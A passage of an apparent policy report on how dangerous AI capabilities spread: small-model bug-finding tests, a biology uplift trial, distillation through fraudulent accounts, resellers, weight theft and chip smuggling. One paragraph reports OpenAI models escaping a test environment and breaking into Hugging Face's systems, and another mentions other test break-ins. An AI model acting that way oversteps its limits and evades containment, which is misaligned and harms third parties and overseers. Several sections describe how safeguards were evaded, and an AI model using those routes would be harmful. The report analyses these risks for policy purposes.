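The main objection is that recognising a flaw in a chosen piece of code is much easier than finding it unaided. Mythos Preview had to search for the relevant code, whereas AISLE chose the function for the models it tested and sometimes added a hint about what to consider. Fort acknowledges this and calls the results an upper bound on what the models could do in a fully autonomous search.

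Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the objection directly. Semgrep, which sells security software, gave the same two flaws to three leading closed models and two that it classed as open-source, first in the whole file and then in the single function. Each model had eight attempts. No model fully identified the OpenBSD flaw when given the whole file. Opus 4.6 missed it all eight times, but identified most or all of it every time when given only the function.

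*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026), a study from University College London, tested three models on six flaws linked to Mythos Preview. Each model was given the file containing the flaw and tools for searching the code, and had three attempts at each flaw. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, a Claude model in 1 and the open-weight Kimi K2 in none. Kimi K2 reported more suspected flaws than either of the other models.

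All three groups used the FreeBSD flaw, so their results for it can be set side by side:

| Test | What the models received | Who found the FreeBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| AISLE | The function, with some context | All eight models |
| Semgrep | The function | All three closed models, 8 of 8 attempts each; Qwen 3.6-plus, 7 of 8 |
| Semgrep | The whole file | GPT-5.4, as its main finding, 2 of 8; no other model did so |
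| David and Gervais | The relevant files and search tools | GPT-5.5, 3 of 3; Claude, 1 of 3; Kimi K2, 0 of 3 |

The London test is weak evidence about the open-weight models of 2026, because it used a version of Kimi K2 from July 2025. The Claude result is also doubtful, because David and Gervais call the model Opus 4.7 but give the technical name of Opus 4, from May 2025. They also gave each model only 15 minutes per stage, while Anthropic has described a larger search with many copies of the model working in parallel. GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models at the time and still missed most of the flaws, so a weak result under these limits doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability.

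In a discussion of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort described the small-model tests as "toy experiments" and pointed to AISLE's record on real software, which is better evidence. By April 2026, outsiders had confirmed more than 180 flaws that AISLE had found in more than 30 projects since mid-2025. These flaws included all 12 security flaws fixed in one release of OpenSSL, the encryption software behind much of the web. AISLE cannot have used Mythos Preview for most of this work, because the work began months before the model existed. AISLE later claimed that it had matched Anthropic on FreeBSD, with each credited for finding three flaws in the same release cycle.

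Older models can help find unknown flaws, at least when experts build a good system around them. Criminal groups may not have such experts. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on patched examples and similarly concluded that the key building blocks were available to anyone, but that making them work reliably was still difficult.

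An attacker does not always need an unknown flaw. Software makers publish descriptions of the flaws they repair, and many users are slow to install the repair. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) tested how well small models can use such a description. Each model received a program's source code and a description of a flaw, and had to produce an input that crashed the faulty version but not the repaired one. It could submit any number of inputs within two hours.

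The researchers ran 12 versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on one graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory. Even the smallest, with 4 billion weights, solved most of the six easier tasks. The four harder tasks required a model with 27 billion weights. The best versions succeeded in 21 of 30 runs and the smallest in 14. In almost every run the researchers examined, including failed ones, the model's output identified the right function and cause. Runs failed because the model did not turn this information into a working input.

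Causing a crash falls well short of taking control of a computer, and ten tasks are a small sample. But the models ran entirely on local hardware, so no company could refuse a request.

### What the biology trial found

Checking whether a biological weapon works is much harder than checking whether a program has crashed. Making a virus requires laboratory skills as well as instructions, and tests of a model's knowledge do not measure whether it can teach those skills.

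*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. The 153 participants, who had little or no laboratory experience, were randomly divided into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants tried to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus, among other tasks.

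Four of the 77 participants with the models (5.2 per cent) completed all three of these core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The results showed some signs of a benefit. About 69 per cent of the group with models successfully grew cells, against 55 per cent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 per cent of novices could complete a task without a model, about 28 per cent could with one, but the true figure could be anywhere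 from 15 to 52 per cent. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial doesn't show what newer models would do, because the participants used models from the summer of 2025. It also doesn't show how much a model would help a trained biologist, who is better able to spot a wrong answer. The researchers provided the laboratory and the materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain, and they tested the steps separately. But they warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since other people may use models more skilfully or with specialised biology tools.

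Models do seem to help non-experts write laboratory instructions. In a study described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. (If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, that would mean about 54 per cent of the group with models.) The institute first saw models write feasible instructions by themselves in late 2024. Given the lags measured for open-weight models, people can probably now download a model that can do this.

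These two studies suggest that older models make dangerous laboratory work easier to plan but only modestly increase a novice's chance of completing it. Restricting newer models could still be useful if one of them can guide a novice through the practical work, but neither study shows whether any can.

### How old models improve after release

People find better ways to use a model after its release, even if its weights stay the same. They write software, called a scaffold, that lets the model run programs, divides long tasks into steps and checks the results. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best scaffolds raised the leading model's average success rate on a set of real programming problems by almost 40 per cent in late 2024, when their effect was greatest. Historically, a new model with only basic software did not match the previous generation's best combination of model and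 scaffold. The difference has shrunk in more recent tests, although the institute is unsure why.

People can also train an open-weight model further for one purpose. García-Carrasco and colleagues cite researchers who did this with a model of only 7 billion weights so that it could attack simulated networks. The model ran on a single graphics card and performed about as well as much larger commercial models. A government that tests a model at its release will not see these later versions.

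A third way is to spend more computing time on each task. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time has an 18 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and an 87 per cent chance in a hundred. Repeated attempts work well for hacking, where a program can often check automatically whether an attack has succeeded, but badly for biology, where each check may take days in a laboratory. They don't help if the model has no chance of success.

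Repeated attempts are becoming cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had fallen about five- to tenfold each year. At that rate, someone with a fixed budget could buy about five to ten times as many attempts at the same level of ability a year later. Much of that saving may come from newer, more efficient models, so the old model itself may not become that much cheaper to run.

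The hardware requirements fall too. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a model running on a single top gaming graphics card, which cost less than $2,500, could match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. In its data, a Qwen model with about 30 billion weights scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025, compared with 52 for OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. Epoch warns that the lag may be somewhat longer in real use, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

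Epoch's data end in August 2025, so the lag may have changed. The Qwen tests of November 2026 suggest that small models have at least kept improving. A compressed model with 27 billion weights, which at 14 gigabytes fits on a gaming card, succeeded in 19 of 30 runs. García-Carrasco and colleagues did not run closed models on the same tasks, so their results can't be used to update the lag. If Epoch's estimate is still roughly right, an ability that now requires rented chips would reach home computers within about a year of first appearing, and data-centre owners would no longer have a chance to notice its use.

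### What only the newest models could do

For months, some abilities existed only in the newest models. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the British institute's expert-level hacking exercises. A year earlier, no model could solve any of them. Mythos Preview was also the first model to carry out a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. Kimi K3, the first open-weight model reported to have done so, did it in July, more than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

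The difference is greatest when a model has to turn a flaw into a working attack. AISLE's small models could explain the FreeBSD flaw but did not find Mythos Preview's way of exploiting it. In the July browser tests, Kimi K3 also fell short at this step, which the best closed models completed about half the time. García-Carrasco and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a similar gap, in which GPT-4 exploited most of a set of recently published flaws and eight open models exploited none. Open-weight models have since narrowed that gap, but people who relied on them had to wait for the improvement.

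The newest models have also used an unknown flaw outside a test. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that some of its strongest models, whose safeguards it had weakened for a test, had escaped the test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the models obtained passwords or other credentials and found a previously unknown flaw in the process. They blame OpenAI's failure to isolate the test properly, which seems fair. But the incident shows that the newest models can exploit more than unpatched software and default passwords.

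James Lewis, a fellow at the think tank CEPA, argues that officials overstated the added risk from Mythos. He points out that hackers have used automated tools to find flaws for years, and that at least four other countries have hacking abilities equal or close to those of the United States. He also says that nobody has produced real-world examples of the danger from AI. The 2025 espionage campaign is such an example, although the hackers used a model much weaker than Mythos. His argument is more convincing for states, which already employ skilled hackers and would mainly gain speed. A small criminal group has no such staff, so a model that can build the whole attack would give it a new ability.

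## Can a restricted model be copied, stolen or used through others?

People whom a licence is meant to exclude may still get an ability that only the newest closed model has. A rival company can train its own model on the restricted model's answers, a foreign user can buy access through someone else's account, and a thief can steal the weights. Most of the public figures on copying and resale come from Anthropic, which does not sell its models in China and since September 2025 has also refused companies elsewhere that are majority Chinese-owned. Its experience is therefore a rough test of how well a rule based on nationality works.

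### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a company trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. It sends the teacher a large number of questions and saves the answers. It then shows the student each question and adjusts the student's weights until the teacher's answer becomes more probable. For a question *x* and an answer made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training reduces the loss

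L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the question and the answer so far. If the student gave that token a probability of 0.1, the token adds 2.3 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.5, it adds only 0.7. After enough examples, the student tends to answer new questions in the teacher's manner too.

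The student never receives the teacher's weights, so distillation copies only the behaviour that appears in the teacher's answers. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are the most useful, because the student can learn the steps as well as the result. Developers of closed models therefore usually show customers only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it. A company can also use the stronger model to mark the student's attempts or write exercises for it.

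Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, as saying that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation. Chinese companies are accused of distilling other developers' models without permission, through false accounts.

### What the developers reported in 2026

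In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google and OpenAI made similar complaints that month. Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that Anthropic told members of Congress in June that people affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts for another 28.8 million exchanges. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much larger numbers.

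| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| Z.ai | None | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

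Alibaba's figure for May to July overlaps with the one in the June letter, so adding the two would double-count some requests. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly three million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A busy software company might also send 850 requests a day, which helps explain why individual accounts were hard to pick out.

Anthropic says that it identified the companies with high confidence. For example, details attached to some requests matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. But outsiders can't check this. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from an American think tank that favours action against distillation, describes the earlier counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic also competes with these companies and has lobbied for measures against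 them. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation at the end of September. This gives Anthropic's claim some support, though OpenAI is a competitor too.

Moonshot denies having distilled its latest model, Kimi K3, from other models. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the whole accusation against Chinese companies but also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry's two claims are consistent if it meant that Chinese companies distil models, but not American models. Anthropic's details are specific enough that a bare denial does not answer them very well.

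### How much ability a copy gains

The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the student model improved. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes a small experiment in which researchers trained an open-weight Llama model with 3 billion weights on worked answers from three commercial models. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and on MATH, a harder set.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
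|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Worked answers from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Worked answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Worked answers from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The student improved greatly on the easy problems. On the hard ones, the worked answers added at most five percentage points to what it got from final answers alone. Part of the gain on GSM8K may also have come from the student learning to write out its working rather than learning arithmetic. These percentages do not carry over to a frontier laboratory, which starts with a far better student and collects far more answers, but they suggest that the benefit depends heavily on whether the student can already almost do the task.

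Lambert suggests in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that answers from a frontier model are probably most useful when a developer enters a new field, such as a physics benchmark on which the American laboratories are far ahead. Training on these answers gives the developer a starting point. To get near the level of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, the developer must then generate and filter more data and do a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds.

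Anthropic puts the benefit higher. In February it wrote that the Chinese laboratories' advances depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. In September it added that, in its own research, distillation gave significant gains in programming and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these companies had collected, though that account does not give their size. The general record can't settle how much distillation helped because, as SCSP acknowledges, benchmark scores do not separate its effect from Chinese engineers' own progress.

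Developers have had limited success in making their models' answers useless for training other models. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine versions of such defences and found most of them ineffective even against simple distillation. The exception was removing the model's written reasoning, but that cut the model's accuracy in mathematics from 78 to 13 per cent, which honest customers would notice. A developer can avoid that loss by letting the model reason in full and showing customers only a summary, as Anthropic does. In *The Distillation Game*, the student model learned less from summaries than from full reasoning, but it still learned something. Anthropic also reports that several laboratories found ways to recover the full reasoning.

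### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within days Kratsios alleged that the company had built it by distilling Anthropic's Fable. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3* reports his claim that Moonshot ran a "sophisticated internal platform" for large-scale distillation of American models and switched its means of access to avoid detection. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports Moonshot's reply that the model's abilities come from its own innovations.

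The dates count against the claim about Fable. Lambert judges that "Fable 5 likely had no impact as a distillation teacher" for Kimi K3. Fable 5 was publicly available for only three days in June and then again from 1 July, so Moonshot had less than three weeks of possible access before the announcement. That is enough time for a short final round of training, but not for much of the long process Lambert describes.

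Anthropic's own evidence supports this. Its September report says that the vast majority of the requests Moonshot relayed in one ten-day period went to Opus, an older and weaker line than Fable. The report mentions Fable by name in only one distillation case, Z.ai's. Kratsios may therefore have been right that Moonshot trained on American models but wrong about which one. If Moonshot trained on Opus, a restriction on Fable would not have prevented the copying.

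Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than its general scores would suggest. Anthropic's filters may explain this, according to The Decoder. They block advanced requests about attacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few good examples of attacks, and a model trained on it would learn programming without learning to exploit flaws. The American models did well in the same tests partly because the testers had switched those filters off.

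The hypothesis is plausible but untested. Moonshot may have spent little effort on hacking, and GLM-5.2 trailed by even more. Anthropic also reports a result that fits the hypothesis poorly. In the company's own experiments, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the collected exchanges had contained little about those subjects. Some dangerous ability seems to transfer along with general reasoning. The hypothesis and this result could both hold if filters slow the transfer of specialised skills without stopping it.

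Z.ai's conduct before it released GLM-5.3 is better evidence that filters matter. According to Anthropic, Z.ai first tried to collect Fable's answers to hacking exercises, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff judged the safeguards to be weaker on Opus 4.6 and on another American developer's best model, so it collected answers from the other developer's model and used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. GLM-5.3 turned out to be good at developing attacks. Fable's strong safeguards protected it, but they didn't prevent Z.ai from teaching its own model similar skills using a less protected one.

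### Buying access from a reseller

People in China who want to use Claude or ChatGPT mostly buy access from resellers, which Chinese developers call transfer stations. A reseller holds accounts in a permitted country, forwards the customer's request under one of them and sends back the answer. The model's developer sees the reseller's account and location. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists among the customers, and says they typically pay 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price.

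Resellers can charge so little because they split subscriptions among many users and collect free trial credit. Some also pay with stolen cards, and some answer with a cheaper model than the one the customer ordered. Resellers may also earn money by selling customers' conversations, which contain real programming problems with worked solutions. In May, Qian could not verify that resellers were selling these records systematically. In September, Anthropic reported that the Chinese company SenseTime had trained on transcripts bought from outside vendors. It also reported that MiniMax had used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and did not disclose who owned it.

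The best measurement of the market covers academic research. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined papers accepted at two leading AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects whose published code called a commercial language model, 21 used at least one unofficial reseller. The researchers then searched for the same resellers elsewhere and found 17 services, whose addresses appeared in 187 papers. The operators of 15 services did not identify themselves, and four services had closed by the time of writing. These numbers are a minimum, because most customers don't publish their code.

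Zhang and colleagues then tested models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek through three popular resellers. They sent each model questions designed to reveal which model was answering, and compared the replies with those from the official services. Of 24 endpoints (one model sold by one reseller), 11 failed this identity test and another three gave answers that differed substantially from the official model's. On a medical examination, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 per cent through the official service and about 37 per cent through the resellers.

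A failed test strongly suggests a swap but doesn't prove it, because the method is probabilistic. The three services may not be typical either, and Zhang and colleagues tested no Claude models. Still, a buyer in this market seems to have had little better than an even chance of getting the advertised model. If so, the leak is smaller than the number of resellers suggests. The risk of a swap won't deter a buyer who can tell from the answers whether the model is good enough, as an attacker often can.

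Anthropic's investigators also found people using Claude in this way for sensitive work. They traced one account to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of those customers used Opus 5 for about an hour to draft a grant application for a state-associated laboratory that studies poxviruses. In a 30-day search for activity linked to what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions, the investigators found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

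Some people used a restricted model without knowing it. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 false accounts, and presented the answers as Kimi's. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with some programmers' requests. Anthropic believes that one of Moonshot's customers was probably affiliated with the Chinese army and was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person. If this is accurate, Anthropic unknowingly served a user whom both its own rules and American export policy aim to keep out, and the user did not know the answers came from Claude.

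Developers have tightened their checks. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government identity document and a live photograph. According to Qian, the market adapted by using forged documents and agents who pay people in poorer countries to pass the check. Each new check raises resellers' costs and may drive out small resellers. It also inconveniences honest customers and increases the trade in other people's identities.

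### Stealing the weights

A distilled model is an imperfect copy, and a reseller's customer can lose access at any moment. Someone who steals the weights keeps the model itself permanently and can train away its refusals, as with an open-weight model. The filters that check requests and answers are separate programs and aren't included with the weights. A thief can therefore use the abilities that Anthropic's safeguards block for paying customers.

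The size of the file helps defenders somewhat. Kimi K3's is 2.8 terabytes, and a thief who could send 100 megabytes a second out of the building would need about eight hours to copy a file that large. At one megabyte a second, copying it would take more than a month, and somebody would be more likely to notice. This is why the January 2025 rule on weights required data centres to limit how fast data could leave.

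*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research institute RAND, proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
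| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

They thought that the top level would take years of further work and that companies would need government help to reach it. Developers say little about which security level they have reached. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security measures, including limits on outgoing data, meant to stop skilled criminals but not the most sophisticated state attackers, which is roughly SL3. Google DeepMind's safety framework of the same year recommended RAND levels for models with particular dangerous abilities, but these are goals and don't show what the company has achieved. Both are the companies' own assessments and are more than a year old.

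No theft of a frontier model's weights from a leading developer appears to have been publicly confirmed. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, since a state that stole a model would have reason to keep quiet, and the victim might not know. Developers do not always notice serious events on their own systems. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests, and Just Security points out that the companies found out only days or weeks later.

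A less powerful model has already leaked. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted the files for anyone to download, and Meta could not get them back. One of the many people with permission to hold the files was able to leak them without a break-in. A licence that keeps the number of authorised copies small reduces that danger.

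### What a nationality-based licence can stop

A licence requirement stops honest foreign customers and keeps developers from knowingly sending weights abroad. Anthropic's experience suggests it would work less well against the other routes. According to Anthropic's September count, companies it had already barred had more than 150 million exchanges with its models in a few months. A government licence requirement would have excluded the same companies, and Anthropic would have had the same difficulty recognising them.

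A developer can be liable for a civil export violation even if it did not know about it, and Just Security argues that being tricked by a user would not automatically excuse it. That gives developers a strong reason to check their customers more thoroughly. But in June, Anthropic responded to the same risk by cutting off everyone's access. Uren thinks the Fable restriction would probably have prevented distillation, but only because it kept everyone from using the model. The resellers are mostly anonymous and abroad, where American penalties hardly reach them.

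Safeguards based on what a user asks for can still work when an identity check has failed. Anthropic describes a researcher who studied how bird flu adapts to mammals and disguised their location to use Claude from a barred country. The filters on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which in Anthropic's estimate gave mainly clerical help. But in two other cases, the company says, such filters let through most of the work on new toxins because the same research could lead to medicines.

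A short list of approved customers, like the one under which Mythos 5 returned in June, has the best record so far. By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which it had ever offered to the general public. It may have missed some attempts, and an approved customer could still leak answers or lend out an account. A customer list also wouldn't stop someone from breaking in and copying the weights.

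## Can smuggled, rented or stolen computing power fill the gap?

Someone who has downloaded or stolen a model's weights still needs chips to run it, and a company needs them to train a frontier model of its own. American rules restrict exports of the best AI chips, but excluded buyers get them from smugglers, rent them in other countries or use them through stolen accounts. How much this helps depends on the task, because running a downloaded model takes tens of chips and training a frontier model takes thousands.

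### Running a model and training one

Kimi K3 is among the largest models anyone can download. Moonshot AI stored most of its 2.8 trillion weights at about four bits (half a byte) each, according to *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the files. At that size, the weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the actual size as 1.56 terabytes. Part of the difference comes from the scaling factor that the format adds for every small group of weights.

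An H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Eighteen of them could hold 1.4 terabytes, but the model's actual files are larger and need 20. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's account, describes running the model on two servers with eight H200s each. The H200 is a later chip with 141 gigabytes of memory. The weights took up about 103 gigabytes on each chip, which left the rest for working memory. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), instructions for a free program that runs models, also lists two such servers as a tested set-up, although the user hit a memory fault in that program and had to switch to another.

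Companies that serve many customers use more chips per copy. NVIDIA's guide *Kimi-K3* lists 32 H200s for one copy. The cloud company Hyperstack reports that Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 chips, because larger groups run the model more efficiently. A criminal group that wants one private copy can do without that efficiency. If an H200 rents for $3 an hour, renting 16 costs about $1,150 a day.

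Training takes much more computation. For each token, Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion of its weights. Running the model takes roughly two operations per weight used, and training takes roughly six, because the computer must also work out how to adjust each weight. If Moonshot trained the model on 30 trillion tokens, which is only an assumption, the main training run took about

6 × (104 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations.

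An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might reach 40 per cent of that in training. On these figures:

| H100s | Copies of Kimi K3 they could hold | Time to train a model like it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 74 years |
| 750 | 37 | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 500 | 54 days |

The real requirement is higher, because developers also run experiments, restart failed runs and train the model further afterwards.

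The middle row is roughly the limit in the November 2026 rule on rented computing power, which is 12 million in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates 790 million TPP, a national quota in the January 2025 rule, with roughly 50,000 H100s. At that ratio, the new limit is about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a press estimate of 750. A company could stay under the limit and still run Kimi K3 for many users, but it would need two years to train a similar model, which would be obsolete by then.

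### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. At the top of the range, most of China's AI computing power would have been smuggled in.

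In the first of two calculations, Epoch collected 12 alleged cases from indictments and news reports, covering the equivalent of 282,000 H100s. It reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of smuggling. If 150,000 of the alleged chips really arrived, the true total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of a quarter, 1.5 million at a tenth, and under 200,000 at four fifths. Epoch based the one-quarter assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

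For the second calculation, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers in China by the chips each might sell in a year. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100. Epoch then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the first method. Epoch combined the two estimates.

There are two earlier estimates. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that estimate to 2025. Epoch converted both into H100 equivalents:

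| Estimate | Years | Central figure | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch used part of the CNAS method to count sellers.

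Customs records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in Epoch's list of cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy very roughly 200,000 H100 equivalents. But trade statistics often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, and some of the servers may have contained no restricted chips.

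Two cases account for nearly 90 per cent of the alleged total. In the larger one, American prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. They value the servers that reached China in April and May 2025 at only $510 million, but also allege that most of the front company's orders ended up there. The plea deal in a smaller but better-established case, over a company called Hao Global, puts the number of chips believed to have reached China at 1,776. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* counts 17 defendants charged in six investigations, and reports the recent arrest of a Californian accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of chips.

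The other large case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and remains an allegation. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's inspectors had found the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch counts the missing 50,000 as possibly diverted, but its model allows that none of them went to China. According to NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*, unnamed sources told the Financial Times that many of the company's chips had gone on to China, and Indonesian police found server racks at a local subsidiary with the chips removed. The police finding does not show where those chips went.

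Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that six months of inspections by American and Malaysian officials and Nvidia found no evidence of illegal transfers (China Money Network, *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026). Nvidia has called the smuggling claims "debunked". But Greenwood and Cameron (2026), in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*, report that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation and has promised to prosecute "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". They mention no charges. Singapore is separately investigating possible false declarations about server purchases.

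Epoch's totals do not show how many smuggled chips ended up in clusters large enough for training. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, enough to run a dozen copies of Kimi K3 but far too few to train it. Some buyers are not AI developers. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports purchases by universities that the United States has blacklisted. But a server order worth hundreds of millions of dollars could fill a training cluster if it all went to one developer.

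### Rented chips

Before the November 2026 rule, Alibaba and ByteDance used Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres to train their latest language models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, chips more than twice as fast as H100s. On the assumptions in the first table, a cluster of that size could complete Kimi K3's main training run in about 16 days. Carnegie also found that at least 11 organisations linked to the Chinese state had sought restricted American technology through foreign cloud services. It described these rentals as open and legal at the time.

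The supply of computing power for rent is large. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s from 2022 to 2025, and that about 9 million of these are available to rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites estimates of 2.7 and 2.8 million H100 equivalents for all the computing power China uses, including what it rents. Epoch's smuggling figures cover only chips that physically entered China, so rented chips are additional.

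The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. Its stated aim, quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, is to make it harder for companies from the restricted countries to train advanced models. Under the rule, exporters need a licence when a data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to such a company. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the restricted countries as the 24 under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, plus Macau. Hong Kong counts as part of China.

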